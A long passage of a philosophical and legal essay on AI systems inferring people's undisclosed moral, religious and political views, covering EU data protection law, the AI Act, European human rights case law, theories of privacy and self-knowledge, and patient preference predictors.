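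Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example of a political opinion that a company infers from someone's browsing history. Current law treats that opinion as sensitive. Under the draft package, only explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have kept that status, so people who had not disclosed their beliefs would have lost the protection.

The Commission deleted the restriction before it published the proposal, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* notes. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the umbrella group of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved."

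The published proposal instead adds an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system. The member states have tried to narrow it. Their compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), limits the exception to data that a developer did not plan to process and took steps to avoid. Developers who find such data must erase them or, if that would mean rebuilding the model, prevent the model from using them to infer outputs. The exception does not cover sensitive data that users supply in their prompts or that developers need for their purpose.

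A company that trained a general-purpose model on Nora's forum might be able to use this exception if her faith happened to come up in a post. A developer who set out to learn residents' unavowed religious or political views could not, because collecting that information would be his purpose. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the proposed exceptions would still weaken protection for inferred sensitive data in practice, particularly in large and opaque systems. That seems plausible, since outsiders can rarely check what a model has retained or how hard a developer tried to remove it.

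The Council agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The position keeps the narrow exception and the duty to delete, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the European Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed sharply about data protection. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Inferred beliefs keep their current protection until the institutions agree.

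### Faces, companies and totals

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that sort individual people by their biometric data to deduce their political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, race, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as her face or gait. The ban would cover a system that guesses individuals' politics from their faces, like the one Engelmann and Nissenbaum discuss. It does not cover a language model that reads what people write, although the model may well guess their beliefs more accurately. If residents could phone the adviser, the ban might apply to a system that analyzed the sound of their voices, but probably not to one that analyzed only their words.

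These rules bind different parties and treat individual and aggregate inferences differently.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Inferring one resident's religion | Estimating how common a religion is in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the Convention | States | A state may not seek to discover it | No general ban, but a state may not make people declare their religion |
| Article 9 of the GDPR | States and companies | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Applies to the personal data behind the estimate, but not to an anonymous total |
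| AI Act ban | States and companies | Prohibited if the system uses biometric data | Does not apply unless the system sorts individuals |

If the town's health service is a public body, the Convention binds it directly. The service could not easily avoid its obligations by hiring a private developer, because the Court held in *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993) that a state can't avoid its obligations by delegating them to private bodies. A company that offered the same adviser on its own initiative would be subject to the GDPR and the AI Act. Residents could not bring a Convention case against the company, but they could argue that the state had failed to protect them from it.

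The GDPR also treats totals differently from profiles. Its preamble describes the result of statistical work as aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. A town-wide total that only shapes how the adviser speaks to everyone can fit that description. But a developer who scores each resident to get the total is still processing sensitive personal data and needs an exception. The exception for statistics requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

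Turkey had also argued that the state needed to record people's religion in the public interest, and its constitutional court had mentioned demographic purposes. The European Court of Human Rights replied that it could not see why demographic purposes required recording religion in civil registers or on identity cards. A legitimate interest in population statistics does not by itself justify keeping a record of each person's religion.

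### Moral views outside the protected categories

The examples so far have concerned religion and politics because Nora's actual view may not qualify for special protection. The GDPR does not define "philosophical beliefs." Guidelines from the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, describe a protected belief as typically a deeply held conscientious belief about the human condition and the world. The European Court of Human Rights used a similar idea in 2002, when it ruled on the case of Diane Pretty, a terminally ill woman who wanted a guarantee that her husband would not be prosecuted if he helped her die. The Court did not doubt that she held her views on assisted suicide firmly, but said that not every opinion or conviction is a belief in the sense of Article 9.

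Nora could cite *Campbell and Cosans v. United Kingdom* (1982), in which the Court accepted two Scottish mothers' opposition to corporal punishment in schools as a philosophical conviction under a related provision. The Court required convictions to be serious, coherent and important, and it thought this one concerned a weighty aspect of human life. What families owe each other is arguably just as weighty. An inference about Nora's view might also reveal a protected belief if the view follows from her religion or a considered feminism, or if the town's parties disagree about care for the elderly.

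Many other moral attitudes would fail this test. Someone may think it acceptable to lie to a dying relative, cut off a difficult brother or keep money a bank paid out by mistake, without holding any wider philosophy. Judgments about particular cases, such as Nora's remark that nobody could blame an exhausted man for stopping, are even less likely to qualify. The law therefore protects a guess about her political party more strongly than a guess about her view of what children owe their parents, although she may care far more about keeping the second private.

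A moral opinion outside the special categories is still personal data when a company attributes it to an identifiable person. The company needs a legal basis, and it will often claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the person's interests. The Council's position would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a legal basis for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen thinks the balancing test would survive. The Council's May draft supports this view because it makes an exception where a person's rights outweigh the company's interest, but the company would do the weighing first, usually without telling the person.

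People may object to such processing, and the Council's position confirms that they could do so for any use of AI. But under current law, they generally have to give grounds relating to their particular situation. Nora might have to explain why a conclusion about filial duty troubles her, which would come close to disclosing her opinion.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from that data. They called inferences "economy class" personal data. One of their examples is a 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application for a Dutch residence permit was not personal data, so applicants had no right under data protection law to see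 it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right against "high-risk" inferences. These invade privacy, could damage a person's reputation, or are hard to verify even though companies use them for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. Afterward, the person could challenge an inference she considered unreasonable.

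The proposal applies to Nora whether or not her view counts as a philosophical belief. A developer would have to justify using a carers' forum to infer its members' views on duty, explain why the adviser needs this information, and disclose that one in three of his flags is wrong. But he might deny that the inference is high-risk if it only changes the tone of the advice. The word "acceptable" also leaves the moral question open, since Mainz and Nissenbaum would give a regulator different answers about Nora's posts.

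Challenging an inference afterward is also awkward for someone who wants to keep quiet. If Nora says the adviser is wrong about her, she has stated a view, and in her case a false one. If she says it is right but should not have inferred her view, she has confirmed what she wanted to withhold. People who applied to have their religion removed from a Turkish register faced a similar difficulty. The duty to justify an inference in advance would serve Nora better, because a regulator could enforce it without asking what she believes.

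## Authority over what one stands for in public

Suppose a regulator approves the developer's methods, the adviser correctly infers that Nora rejects the duty to take in a parent, and nobody ever sees the inference. Nora could still object that the adviser treats this view as her position though she has never put it forward. She would be claiming authority over which views she stands behind. This resembles a patient's authority over her treatment, but it concerns a stance rather than a medical decision. It is also close to the interest in controlling one's self-presentation that Marmor describes, except that here nobody has learned anything about her.

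Thomas Nagel defends this authority by appealing to the needs of social life, Noëmi Manders-Huits and Jeroen van den Hoven by appealing to moral growth, and Richard Moran by appealing to what it is to make up one's mind.

### Reticence and social life

Nagel published his essay "Concealment and Exposure" in 1998, during the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. He thought something had gone wrong with privacy in the United States, and his explanation starts from what he calls "the sheer chaotic, tropical luxuriance of the inner life." In *Concealment And Exposure*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, D'Arcy says Nagel thinks people could not deal with one another if all of this came out. They hold much of it back and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. The resulting public self is partly a fiction, but a person controls it enough to identify with it, at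 least in part.

Nagel does not consider this dishonest, because everyone understands the convention. He argues that if it broke down, private thoughts and feelings would enter public life and cause constant quarrels, and the public would begin to supervise people's thoughts.

Suppose Nora's sister has given up her job to look after her husband's mother. Nora thinks nobody owes a parent that much, but she also admires her sister and feels guilty about their own father. At dinner she asks how the old woman is and offers to help on Sunday. A system that describes Nora as someone who rejects filial duty has picked one of her several real attitudes and treated it as her position. On Nagel's account, people need to make that choice themselves in order to live together. So even an accurate description can do harm if the system acts as though Nora had raised the subject.

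This argument applies best to a system that several people share or whose behavior others can see. When Nora uses the adviser alone, it can't spoil a family dinner. But if she knows that it is always inferring what she really thinks, she may feel that even her private thoughts are being supervised.

Nagel also wants public institutions, and even etiquette, not to try to correct private attitudes. D'Arcy objects that this protects bigotry, such as a sexist employer's contempt for the women who work for him. In a more sympathetic review, *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*, Gardner points out that Nagel knows people have used appeals to privacy to hide grotesque abuses, and that he offers no hiding place for injustices people commit in private. A brother who thinks care is women's work may keep that opinion to himself, but he can't use reticence to excuse leaving all the work to his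 sister. An adviser could point out the unequal division without attributing any opinion to him.

### Classification from outside

In *Moral identification in Identity Management Systems*, Manders-Huits and van den Hoven discuss the records organizations use to decide how to treat people. Their main example is an electronic health record that the Netherlands was developing. They define moral autonomy as the capacity to shape one's own "moral biography," which includes reflecting on one's choices and revising them without pressure to fit a socially desired identity. A record can interfere with this by continuing to present a person as she once was. An old doctor's visit for an infected piercing may reveal tastes that a patient no longer wants anyone to associate with her, and labels such as "unstable" or "promiscuous" can do more harm.

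Part of this argument comes from Bernard Williams, who wrote that we owe each person "an effort at identification." A man may be a miner proudly, unwillingly or for lack of alternatives, and someone who sees only his job title misses this. The argument also draws on David Velleman, who thinks people have a deeper interest in being recognized as self-presenting creatures than in presenting any particular image. A stereotype can therefore wrong someone even if she is not ashamed of the trait it picks out, because it leaves her no room to present herself.

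The label "rejects filial duty" may be true of Nora and still omit most of what matters to her. Perhaps she came to the view reluctantly, after nursing her father for two years, and wishes she didn't hold it. The developer also had to create the category before he could put her in it. *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* likewise describes surveillance in general as actively producing categories, narratives and norms rather than passively observing people.

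Manders-Huits and van den Hoven ask for "epistemic modesty" from anyone who claims to know who someone is. When an organization has to write part of a person's record, they think the person should have a right to authorize and correct it when appropriate. That right would help people the adviser misjudges, but Nora could hardly use it without taking a position on the question she declined to answer. A developer could instead show modesty by recording only that she asked about nursing-home fees and deleting the entry after a few months.

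Part of their argument seems too strong. They say that outsiders can never know a person as she knows herself, but neither can her friends, and anyone can still be right about a single belief of hers. Their point about change is more convincing. People revise their moral views, and that is harder when every institution they deal with keeps treating them according to the old ones.

### Making up one's mind

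Moran's (2004) argument in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, a summary of his book on self-knowledge, concerns belief itself. He distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. They answer a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering a state of mind that already exists, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision or commitment.

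Questions about belief can be deliberative too. If someone asks Nora whether she believes that children must take in their parents, she will normally think about what parents and children owe each other rather than reread her forum posts for clues. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers the question "Do I believe this?" by answering the question "Is this true?" He calls an answer reached this way an avowal.

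This explains why she can say what she believes without evidence about herself. If her reasoning determines what she believes, she settles the question by finishing the reasoning. An observer may use evidence to predict what she will conclude, but he can't draw the conclusion for her. Moran illustrates the difference with Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but she doesn't believe it" is an ordinary remark, while "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is absurd, because a speaker who states her own belief normally endorses it as true.

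A model that ascribes a view to Nora can be right that she holds it, as a neighbor or any other observer can, but it can't endorse the view on her behalf. A developer may therefore treat the model's output as a report about Nora, but never as a statement from her.

For Moran, an avowal can be private. Nora has already made up her mind, so she may have avowed her view in his sense without professing it to the town. His argument does not show that she is entitled to keep it quiet. To defend her silence, she needs a further reason why she should choose when to become answerable to other people, and Nagel, Manders-Huits and van den Hoven offer such reasons. Moran's argument is more useful to someone who is still making up their mind.

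### A resident who has not decided

Ruth, another resident, has an elderly mother who has started having falls. Ruth feels drawn to the view that children have no duty to take in their parents. She reads arguments for it, asks the adviser about care home fees, and feels relieved when she pictures her mother in a home. She also suspects that this relief makes the arguments seem better than they are. She has not endorsed the view, but the adviser estimates an 80 percent probability that she rejects the duty.

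This is a mistake as a claim about what Ruth believes now, because the adviser has recorded an inclination as a conviction. The figure might still be a good forecast. Suppose 50 of the 600 silent residents whom the developer counts as accepting the duty are undecided like Ruth, and 40 of them will eventually reject it. An 80 percent forecast would then be accurate for the group. But if the developer adds those 40 to the 400 who reject the duty now, he will report 440 dissenters, 40 of whom have not yet reached a view.

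Ruth herself could learn something from the forecast. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, discusses Jane Heal's example of someone who is asked to take on a burdensome task and tries to judge whether he can be trusted with it by thinking about his shame at an earlier failure. Moran agrees that a person can look at himself from outside in this way and still take responsibility for himself. Ruth might similarly realize that she is leaning further toward rejecting the duty than she thought, and ask whether she is just tired. But a model's prediction that she will reject the duty is no reason to think that the duty doesn't exist. If she relied on the forecast to decide, she would be using a fact about herself to answer a question about what she owes her mother.

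Corbi (2007) argues that Moran separates the theoretical and deliberative attitudes too sharply, and that some of what Moran describes as movement between them happens within deliberation. Ruth's relief is a plausible example. It may tell her something about how much she can give, so noticing it is part of thinking about what she owes. Observations about her then matter more than Moran's account suggests, but she still has to decide how much the relief should count.

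The forecast could also influence the result. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven note that when a person learns or even suspects that others have judged him, he may see himself differently and change how he behaves. If the adviser stops mentioning family duty to Ruth and suggests only nursing homes, she will hear less from one side while she is deciding. Suppose only 25 of the 50 undecided residents would have rejected the duty without this treatment, but 40 do so with it. The 80 percent forecast then comes true partly because the adviser acted on it, and a developer who checks only whether his forecasts were accurate will not notice. Ruth therefore has a complaint even if the adviser turns out to be right about her.

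### When people are wrong about themselves

People misreport their attitudes, sometimes because it suits them. Suppose Martin tells everyone that adult children must take in their aging parents, but goes weeks without calling his own mother. An AI adviser with access to his messages might seem a better judge of his views than he is.

Moran concedes that people do not form most of their beliefs through deliberation, and he calls their capacity to determine their beliefs by reflection "partial, fragile, and imperfect." A person has first-person authority only to the extent that his reasons determine his attitudes. If Martin's declaration has no effect on how he thinks or acts, an observer may well know his mind better than he does.

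It doesn't follow that the observer should replace Martin's declaration with another. Martin's neighbors can doubt that he means what he says and still hold him to it. They can call him a hypocrite because he has professed the duty. If they took his conduct as his real position, they would have to regard him as consistent in rejecting the duty, and they could no longer call him a hypocrite.

Implicit attitudes raise a similar difficulty, because they guide conduct whether or not the person who has them endorses them. Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but associates women with the home, might pass over a female applicant without knowing why. Moran distinguishes taking internal responsibility for an attitude, which means standing behind it for reasons, from taking external responsibility, which means trying to control or redirect it, as people do with a phobia.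 Frank can take external responsibility for his association, for example by asking for applications without names. An AI system could help him do this if he wanted it to, but it should not record the view that women belong at home as his opinion.

The same distinction helps with the resident who sincerely accepts the duty but keeps asking about nursing homes. The adviser can tell her about them because she asks, without addressing her as someone who has rejected the duty. These replies narrow the autonomy objection, because much of what a good adviser responds to, such as exhaustion or fear, is not a stance that anyone has authority to adopt or withhold.

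### Judging people by what they do

Neighbors often judge each other by their behavior, usually without wronging anyone. Rumbold and Wilson leave judgments of character to the moral community. If a neighbor may conclude from Nora's conduct that she rejects the duty, it is not obvious why a developer may not use a model to draw the same conclusion.

One answer, which Manders-Huits and van den Hoven take from Moran, is that a fair judgment of a person requires all the evidence, including her attitude to what she did. If a man put his mother in a home and is ashamed of it, his shame is a further fact about him. This view allows people to judge others by their conduct, but it counts against judging someone from a few messages that don't show how she sees what she is doing.

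The consequences also differ. Nora can argue with a neighbor, and other neighbors may think differently. An organization's record can determine what services and opportunities she gets, and she may never see it. But this is a difference of degree, since gossip can ruin someone in a small town, and a developer could build an adviser that asks people about their reasons. So Nora has no general claim against others forming an opinion about what her views are, but she has a better claim that they must not present that opinion as her declaration or treat it as settling what she would be willing to defend.

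### Known facts that people leave unmentioned

Even when everyone knows what a person thinks, there can be good reasons not to acknowledge it. Berstler, in *The Structure of Open Secrets*, gives an exact account of one way this happens. A fact is an open secret in a group if it meets these conditions:

- It is true.
- Most of the group jointly believe it, which means that they believe it, believe that the others believe it, and so on.
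- A social norm forbids acknowledging it.
- The joint belief and the norm are themselves open secrets, so people may not mention those either.

By this definition, the dissent of the town's 300 silent residents is not an open secret, because most of their neighbors don't know about it.

Berstler thinks that norms of open secrecy may be justified in cases like the following two. In the first, a grandmother leaves an unfair share of her money to her favorite son, Chet. The whole family knows this, but for years they say the will was fair, because Chet would otherwise make a scene and cut himself off from them. In the second, coworkers find out that a colleague has a "fursona," an animal character that people dress up as, often for sexual reasons. They have no legitimate reason to discuss it, and everyone may be relieved not to.

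A similar silence might protect Nora's family. Suppose her husband and sister both know that she moved her father into a home partly because she thinks children have no duty to take in their parents, but they all talk about it as the doctor's recommendation. If the three of them share an account with the adviser, and the adviser mentions Nora's "view that this is not a family obligation," nobody learns anything new, but her sister now has to answer or pointedly say nothing. Berstler (2023), in a talk also called *The Structure of Open Secrets*, quotes Nagel's explanation of the change, which is that what people acknowledge determines what they must deal with together, so they can disregard even a universally known fact if nobody acknowledges it.

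Open secrets can also protect serious wrongdoing. Berstler's main example is Hollywood's silence about the producer Harvey Weinstein. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* quotes Berstler's conclusion that norms against acknowledging open secrets "are often moral disasters." People who can't acknowledge a fact can't openly deliberate about it or pool what they know. They also find it hard to argue against the norm, because mentioning it breaks it.

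Developers could use a safer kind of rule, which Berstler calls an exclusion norm. Under such a norm, a group knows a fact but agrees not to treat it as a reason for certain actions. For example, a hiring committee may know which universities the candidates attended but agree to ignore it, and its members can remind each other of the agreement or propose changing it. The developer could likewise publish a rule that the adviser must not change its moral tone because of what it suspects about a user's convictions. Residents could then criticize the rule openly, which they could not do if the adviser hid both its guesses and its policy on using them.

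Older work on manners supports this kind of restraint. Sloan and Warner (2016), in *The Self, the Stasi, the NSA*, credit the sociologist Georg Simmel with observing that people voluntarily limit what they know about each other in their various roles. *Transparency, Privacy and Civil Inattention* likewise defends disregarding what others do in a shared public space, but only when it has no public relevance. Residents' views about filial duty may well have public relevance in a town deciding how its health service should advise families.

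### Influence on a shared system

Suppose the developer attributes no view to any individual, but estimates that 40 percent of the town rejects the duty and changes the adviser's tone for all users. He has respected Nora's authority if it covers only the views others attribute to her, but he may not have if it also covers what her views may influence.

People often influence shared arrangements without choosing to. When enough residents take the same shortcut across a park, the council may pave the path without asking what any of them stand for. The path shows where people walk. Similarly, the 40 percent estimate shows that the adviser would be wrong to present the duty as common ground. It is hard to see how Nora could have a right to keep the adviser misinformed about the town.

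But the developer might instead reason that because 400 residents favor a certain outlook, the adviser should give it 40 percent of the weight. He would then be counting their views as votes, although 300 of them never cast one. Nora may have kept quiet because she thinks her view is suspiciously convenient for her, or because she would rather leave the matter to people who are caring for a parent at home. By counting her view, the developer would give public weight to a position she has withheld.

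He can test which kind of reasoning he is using by imagining that all 300 ask him not to let their views count. It would still be false that nearly everyone in town accepts the duty, so he could still stop the adviser from implying that they do. But he could no longer claim the 300's support for a new outlook. Nora's authority therefore seems to extend to her views' influence when it depends on treating her as having taken a side.

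Other residents also have an interest in how private convictions enter a shared system. Mokrosinska (2017), in *Privacy and Autonomy*, argues that people who disagree deeply can each be self-governing only if their common laws and policies rest on reasons that all of them can accept. In politics, they should therefore withhold commitments that others could not accept as reasons, and leave them unacknowledged if they are already known. An adviser run by a public health service is arguably close enough to a policy for this argument to apply, though a private company's chatbot may not be.

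Suppose some residents accept the duty because they believe daughters exist to serve their families. At a public meeting, they would have to defend this belief or find a better argument. If a model learns the attitude from private messages, the attitude can affect the advice every daughter in town receives without anybody having to defend it. Mokrosinska prefers a version of her account, based on Cristina Lafont's work, in which citizens may bring any reason into politics as long as they can answer objections that appeal to shared values such as equal freedom. When a system acts on an inferred attitude, the people who hold it don't know they have anything to answer.

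This argument does not protect every silence. If a resident rejects the duty because caring for her father would ruin her health, anyone could accept that reason, so Mokrosinska's account would not keep it out of politics. Feminist critics have warned that treating family life as private can hide the exploitation of women. Mokrosinska replies that, on the version she prefers, domestic life does not stay off the political agenda merely because people disagree about it. Daughters who do most of the caring can publicly ask others to justify the arrangement without knowing what Nora privately believes.

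## Acting on a predicted preference in place of a person's decision

Hospitals often have to act on a guess about what someone wants. For example, when a patient is unconscious after a head injury and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to decide whether to keep her on a ventilator as she would have decided herself. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. They have debated for more than a decade whether an algorithm should help surrogates apply it, and have had to ask whether a correct prediction is enough to respect someone.

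### Predicting from a survey or from a person's own texts

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, report that when it is medically unclear which treatment is better, relatives and other surrogates identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance. Many also find the responsibility distressing.

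In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) worked out how to build a "patient preference predictor" for such patients. Researchers would put 110 to 130 questions to a representative sample of adults. Some would cover personal characteristics, from age and income to religion and political views. Others would describe medical scenarios, specifying how impaired the patient is, how burdensome the treatment would be, and how likely each outcome is. Researchers would then use a statistical model to identify which characteristics go with which choices. In one example, a 57-year-old woman with a college education has less than a 1 percent chance of recovering her ability to reason, remember and communicate. The model would use the answers of people like her to estimate whether she would want treatment. Doctors and surrogates would consult it only if they knew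 neither what a patient wanted nor which treatment was best for that patient.

Critics objected that a patient's age and education are not her reasons for wanting anything. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized version, which they call the P4. Developers would further train a language model on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records or questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly she would feel about it and how much she would want her family involved. Ideally, she would give permission while she still could. If she hadn't, doctors could ask her relatives, use only public material, go ahead anyway or do without the P4. Earp and colleagues do not choose among these options.

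The P4 can miss attitudes that people don't avow. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) quote critics who note that fear of judgment affects what people say in public. Earp and colleagues reply that people also present polished versions of themselves in ordinary care planning, for instance by stressing family values over personal freedom. That is a fair reply if the alternative is a conventional advance directive. But in a town where children are supposed to take in their parents, a model trained on a woman's public posts might predict that she wants to live with her daughter when she would hate to.

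### The Swiss test

In 2025, Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues published the first test of a patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health and aging, according to the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used only demographic data, the second used data that hospitals are likely to have in electronic records, and the third used richer information about individual preferences. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other four.

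All three models did better than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Judging that figure requires knowing how common the majority answer was. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, an earlier analysis of the Swiss survey, found that 65.2 percent of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, guessing "yes" for everybody would have been right about 65 percent of the time. The developer in the invented town should make the same comparison. If he guessed that every silent resident accepts the duty to take in a parent, he would be right about 600 of 900, or 67 percent, without reading anything they wrote.

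The earlier analysis also found that only 9.3 percent of respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. People who overestimated the chance of survival were more likely to want resuscitation. A model that predicted everyone's answer perfectly would therefore reproduce some choices based on a mistake.

The Swiss models did not learn from people's emails or posts. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed a detailed prototype of the P4. They are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the simulations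 would have matched 68 percent. Unlike the silent residents, these participants had agreed to a long interview about their lives.

### What a person decides and what fits her values

In *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan argues that people who appeal to autonomy may have either of two concerns in mind. One is authenticity, the extent to which a choice or outcome fits a person's deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, a person's control over what is properly hers to control.

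Schwan adapts a case from David Enoch to illustrate authenticity. Chris arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion to survive. He is a Christian Scientist and would refuse it if he were awake. Schwan is inclined to think the doctors should withhold the transfusion because it conflicts with Chris's convictions, even though he isn't deciding anything.

Schwan illustrates sovereignty with the case of Hugo, who is running late for a talk, so you offer to pick up his lunch. You know he has just started a low-carb diet, but when you text to ask whether he wants a salad or a hoagie, he asks for the hoagie. Schwan thinks you should bring him the hoagie because it is his lunch and he has decided, even though a prediction based on his commitments might well have favored the salad.

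Predicting a person's decision correctly is different from letting her make it, so a predictor can help with authenticity but can't give anyone sovereignty. Chris loses nothing by this, since no one can ask him. Nora is more like Hugo, because someone asked for her opinion and she declined to give it. If she complains that the adviser acted on her view anyway, telling her that the adviser's new outlook fits her values doesn't answer her complaint.

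Acting on a predicted preference might not even fit the person's own attitudes. Nora rejects the duty to take in a parent, but she may also be committed to keeping out of other families' affairs. A developer who infers the first attitude and ignores the second has an incomplete picture of what she cares about.

The developer might reply that Nora's silence gets in the way of her values. Earp and colleagues agree with a later argument by Schwan that the P4 should predict which treatment fits a patient's values, even if she would have decided otherwise. In their example, a patient's morbid fear of needles always kept her from consenting to intravenous drugs, but doctors should not withhold the drugs for that reason once she is incapacitated. Some residents may likewise be silent because they are too frightened to say what they would like to. But the developer can't assume this about Nora, who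 may consider her opinion her own business.

A person who stays silent doesn't have to show that her reasons are good ones. Schwan describes Dilara, a woman with dementia who refuses dialysis because she wants her blood to stay in her body. She can't understand the treatment, but Schwan argues that she has still made a decision about something that is hers to control. That decision carries weight, though other considerations may outweigh it. If Dilara's refusal carries weight, so does the refusal of a healthy adult who understands what she is declining to do.

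Substituted judgment also creates a problem for the developer if he applies it strictly. It requires him to decide as the person would, and Nora has already decided not to put her view forward.

### Right results and the reasons behind them

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, says that E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler convincingly defend the original predictor against several autonomy objections. One objection is that the predictor relies on facts a patient would not accept as reasons, such as where she was born. Jardas and colleagues answer that the predictor uses these facts only as evidence. If people born in the American Midwest more often refuse aggressive treatment, a patient's birthplace helps doctors guess what she wants, but they are not withholding treatment *because* she is from the Midwest.

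They also argue that a patient's treatment, such as a breathing tube, becomes part of her life in a way that her surrogate's reasons for choosing it do not. They imagine a game show on which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your medical preferences. You would presumably want your spouse to use whatever method worked best, even if it involved facts that you yourself would never consider.

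The distinction between evidence and reasons applies to moral views too. A developer can learn what Nora thinks from the nursing home fees she compares, although the fees are not why she thinks it. But a moral outlook is harder to get right without knowing the reasons behind it. Suppose Nora rejects a duty to take in aging parents because she believes nobody can owe a debt she never agreed to, while another resident rejects it because professionals usually give better care. They agree about most parents in the town. If the only nursing home within reach is bad, however, the second resident may think a son should take his mother in, and Nora will not. An adviser that has learned only their shared conclusion can't apply either view to this case.

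Another part of the defense counts against the developer. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want her to succeed. If a friend of Parfit's then helped her, he might be doing something nice, but he would not be respecting Parfit's autonomy, because the stranger's career is not part of Parfit's life. Nora's opinion is largely about what other people owe their parents. Even if she would be pleased to hear the adviser tell strangers that they have no such duty, the developer could not claim to be respecting her autonomy by arranging it.

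Nora's silence is different because it is something she does. On their account, a person's life includes how she affects other people as well as what happens to her, so Nora's choice not to influence her neighbors on this question is part of her life.

### Preferences about being predicted

Mainz objects that many people have strong higher-order preferences about how others predict what they want. A patient may not want an algorithm to reduce her to her demographic group, and Earp and colleagues add that she may not want anyone to consult her social media posts. Mainz calls this a pro tanto reason against the predictor, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, and does not claim that it is enough to reject the predictor.

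Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler discussed a similar conflict, in which a woman named Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident and her surrogate knows she didn't want her birthplace to influence decisions about her. If he enters her birthplace anyway, the prediction has a 75 percent chance of matching what she would want, compared with 55 percent if he leaves it out. They agree that her wish gives him a reason to leave it out, but deny that this reason comes from autonomy, which on their view concerns the treatment she receives. They think getting the treatment right should usually matter more.

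This may not be the right way to describe Tilquin's wish, since it also concerns how others treat her. But whatever its basis, honoring the wish would raise her risk of getting the wrong treatment by 20 percentage points. Nora would lose almost nothing if her wish were honored. If the developer leaves her out, he knows slightly less about the town, and she receives advice that isn't based on a guess about her opinion. Mainz's objection is therefore stronger against inferring Nora's moral views than against the medical predictor it was meant for.

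Patients' support for a predictor is also weak evidence of what residents would accept. In a survey that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler cite, nearly 80 percent of patients wanted doctors or relatives to use one if it made predictions more accurate, and 15 percent did not want it used at all. Those who said yes were thinking of an emergency in which someone would have to decide for them. They might feel differently about a company predicting their moral opinions while they were well.

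Earp and colleagues would meet Mainz's objection by making the P4 voluntary and letting people exclude particular sources. A chatbot could offer a similar choice, but it should cover moral views in general, because a resident who had to exclude filial duty by name would be drawing attention to it.

They also hope that the P4 might infer higher-order preferences from a patient's texts, though they call this an open question. If the patient is unconscious and left no instructions, there may be no better way to learn how she wanted others to decide. With Nora, the same inference would make the problem worse, because the developer would have to look more closely into her private attitudes to find out whether she minded his looking into them.

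### Digital twins

Earp and colleagues describe the P4 as a kind of "digital psychological twin." Starke and Jox, two of the researchers behind the Swiss test, had criticized this idea a year before the test appeared. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), they warn that a language model may fall back on the opinions most common in its original training data while using the patient's favorite phrases. It would then have only "the persuasive appearance of speaking on the incapacitated person's behalf." They also note that such models sometimes change their answer when someone rephrases the question, a flaw that would disqualify a human surrogate.

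Starke and Jox's main argument does not depend on these faults. They think that respect for autonomy requires understanding a patient's reasoning, through a relationship with her and knowledge of her story, and that only another autonomous being can fully provide it. They doubt that keeping a human in charge would solve the problem, because no surrogate could realistically overrule a predictor that had proved more accurate than relatives.

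The demand for understanding seems too strong. As Earp and colleagues point out, a relative can report what a patient said last week without knowing why she said it, and few people would call that disrespectful. A model could also direct the family to an email in which the patient said she never wanted to live in such a state, and they could judge how much weight it deserved. In any case, people decide how to use a predictor, and they can use it respectfully or disrespectfully.

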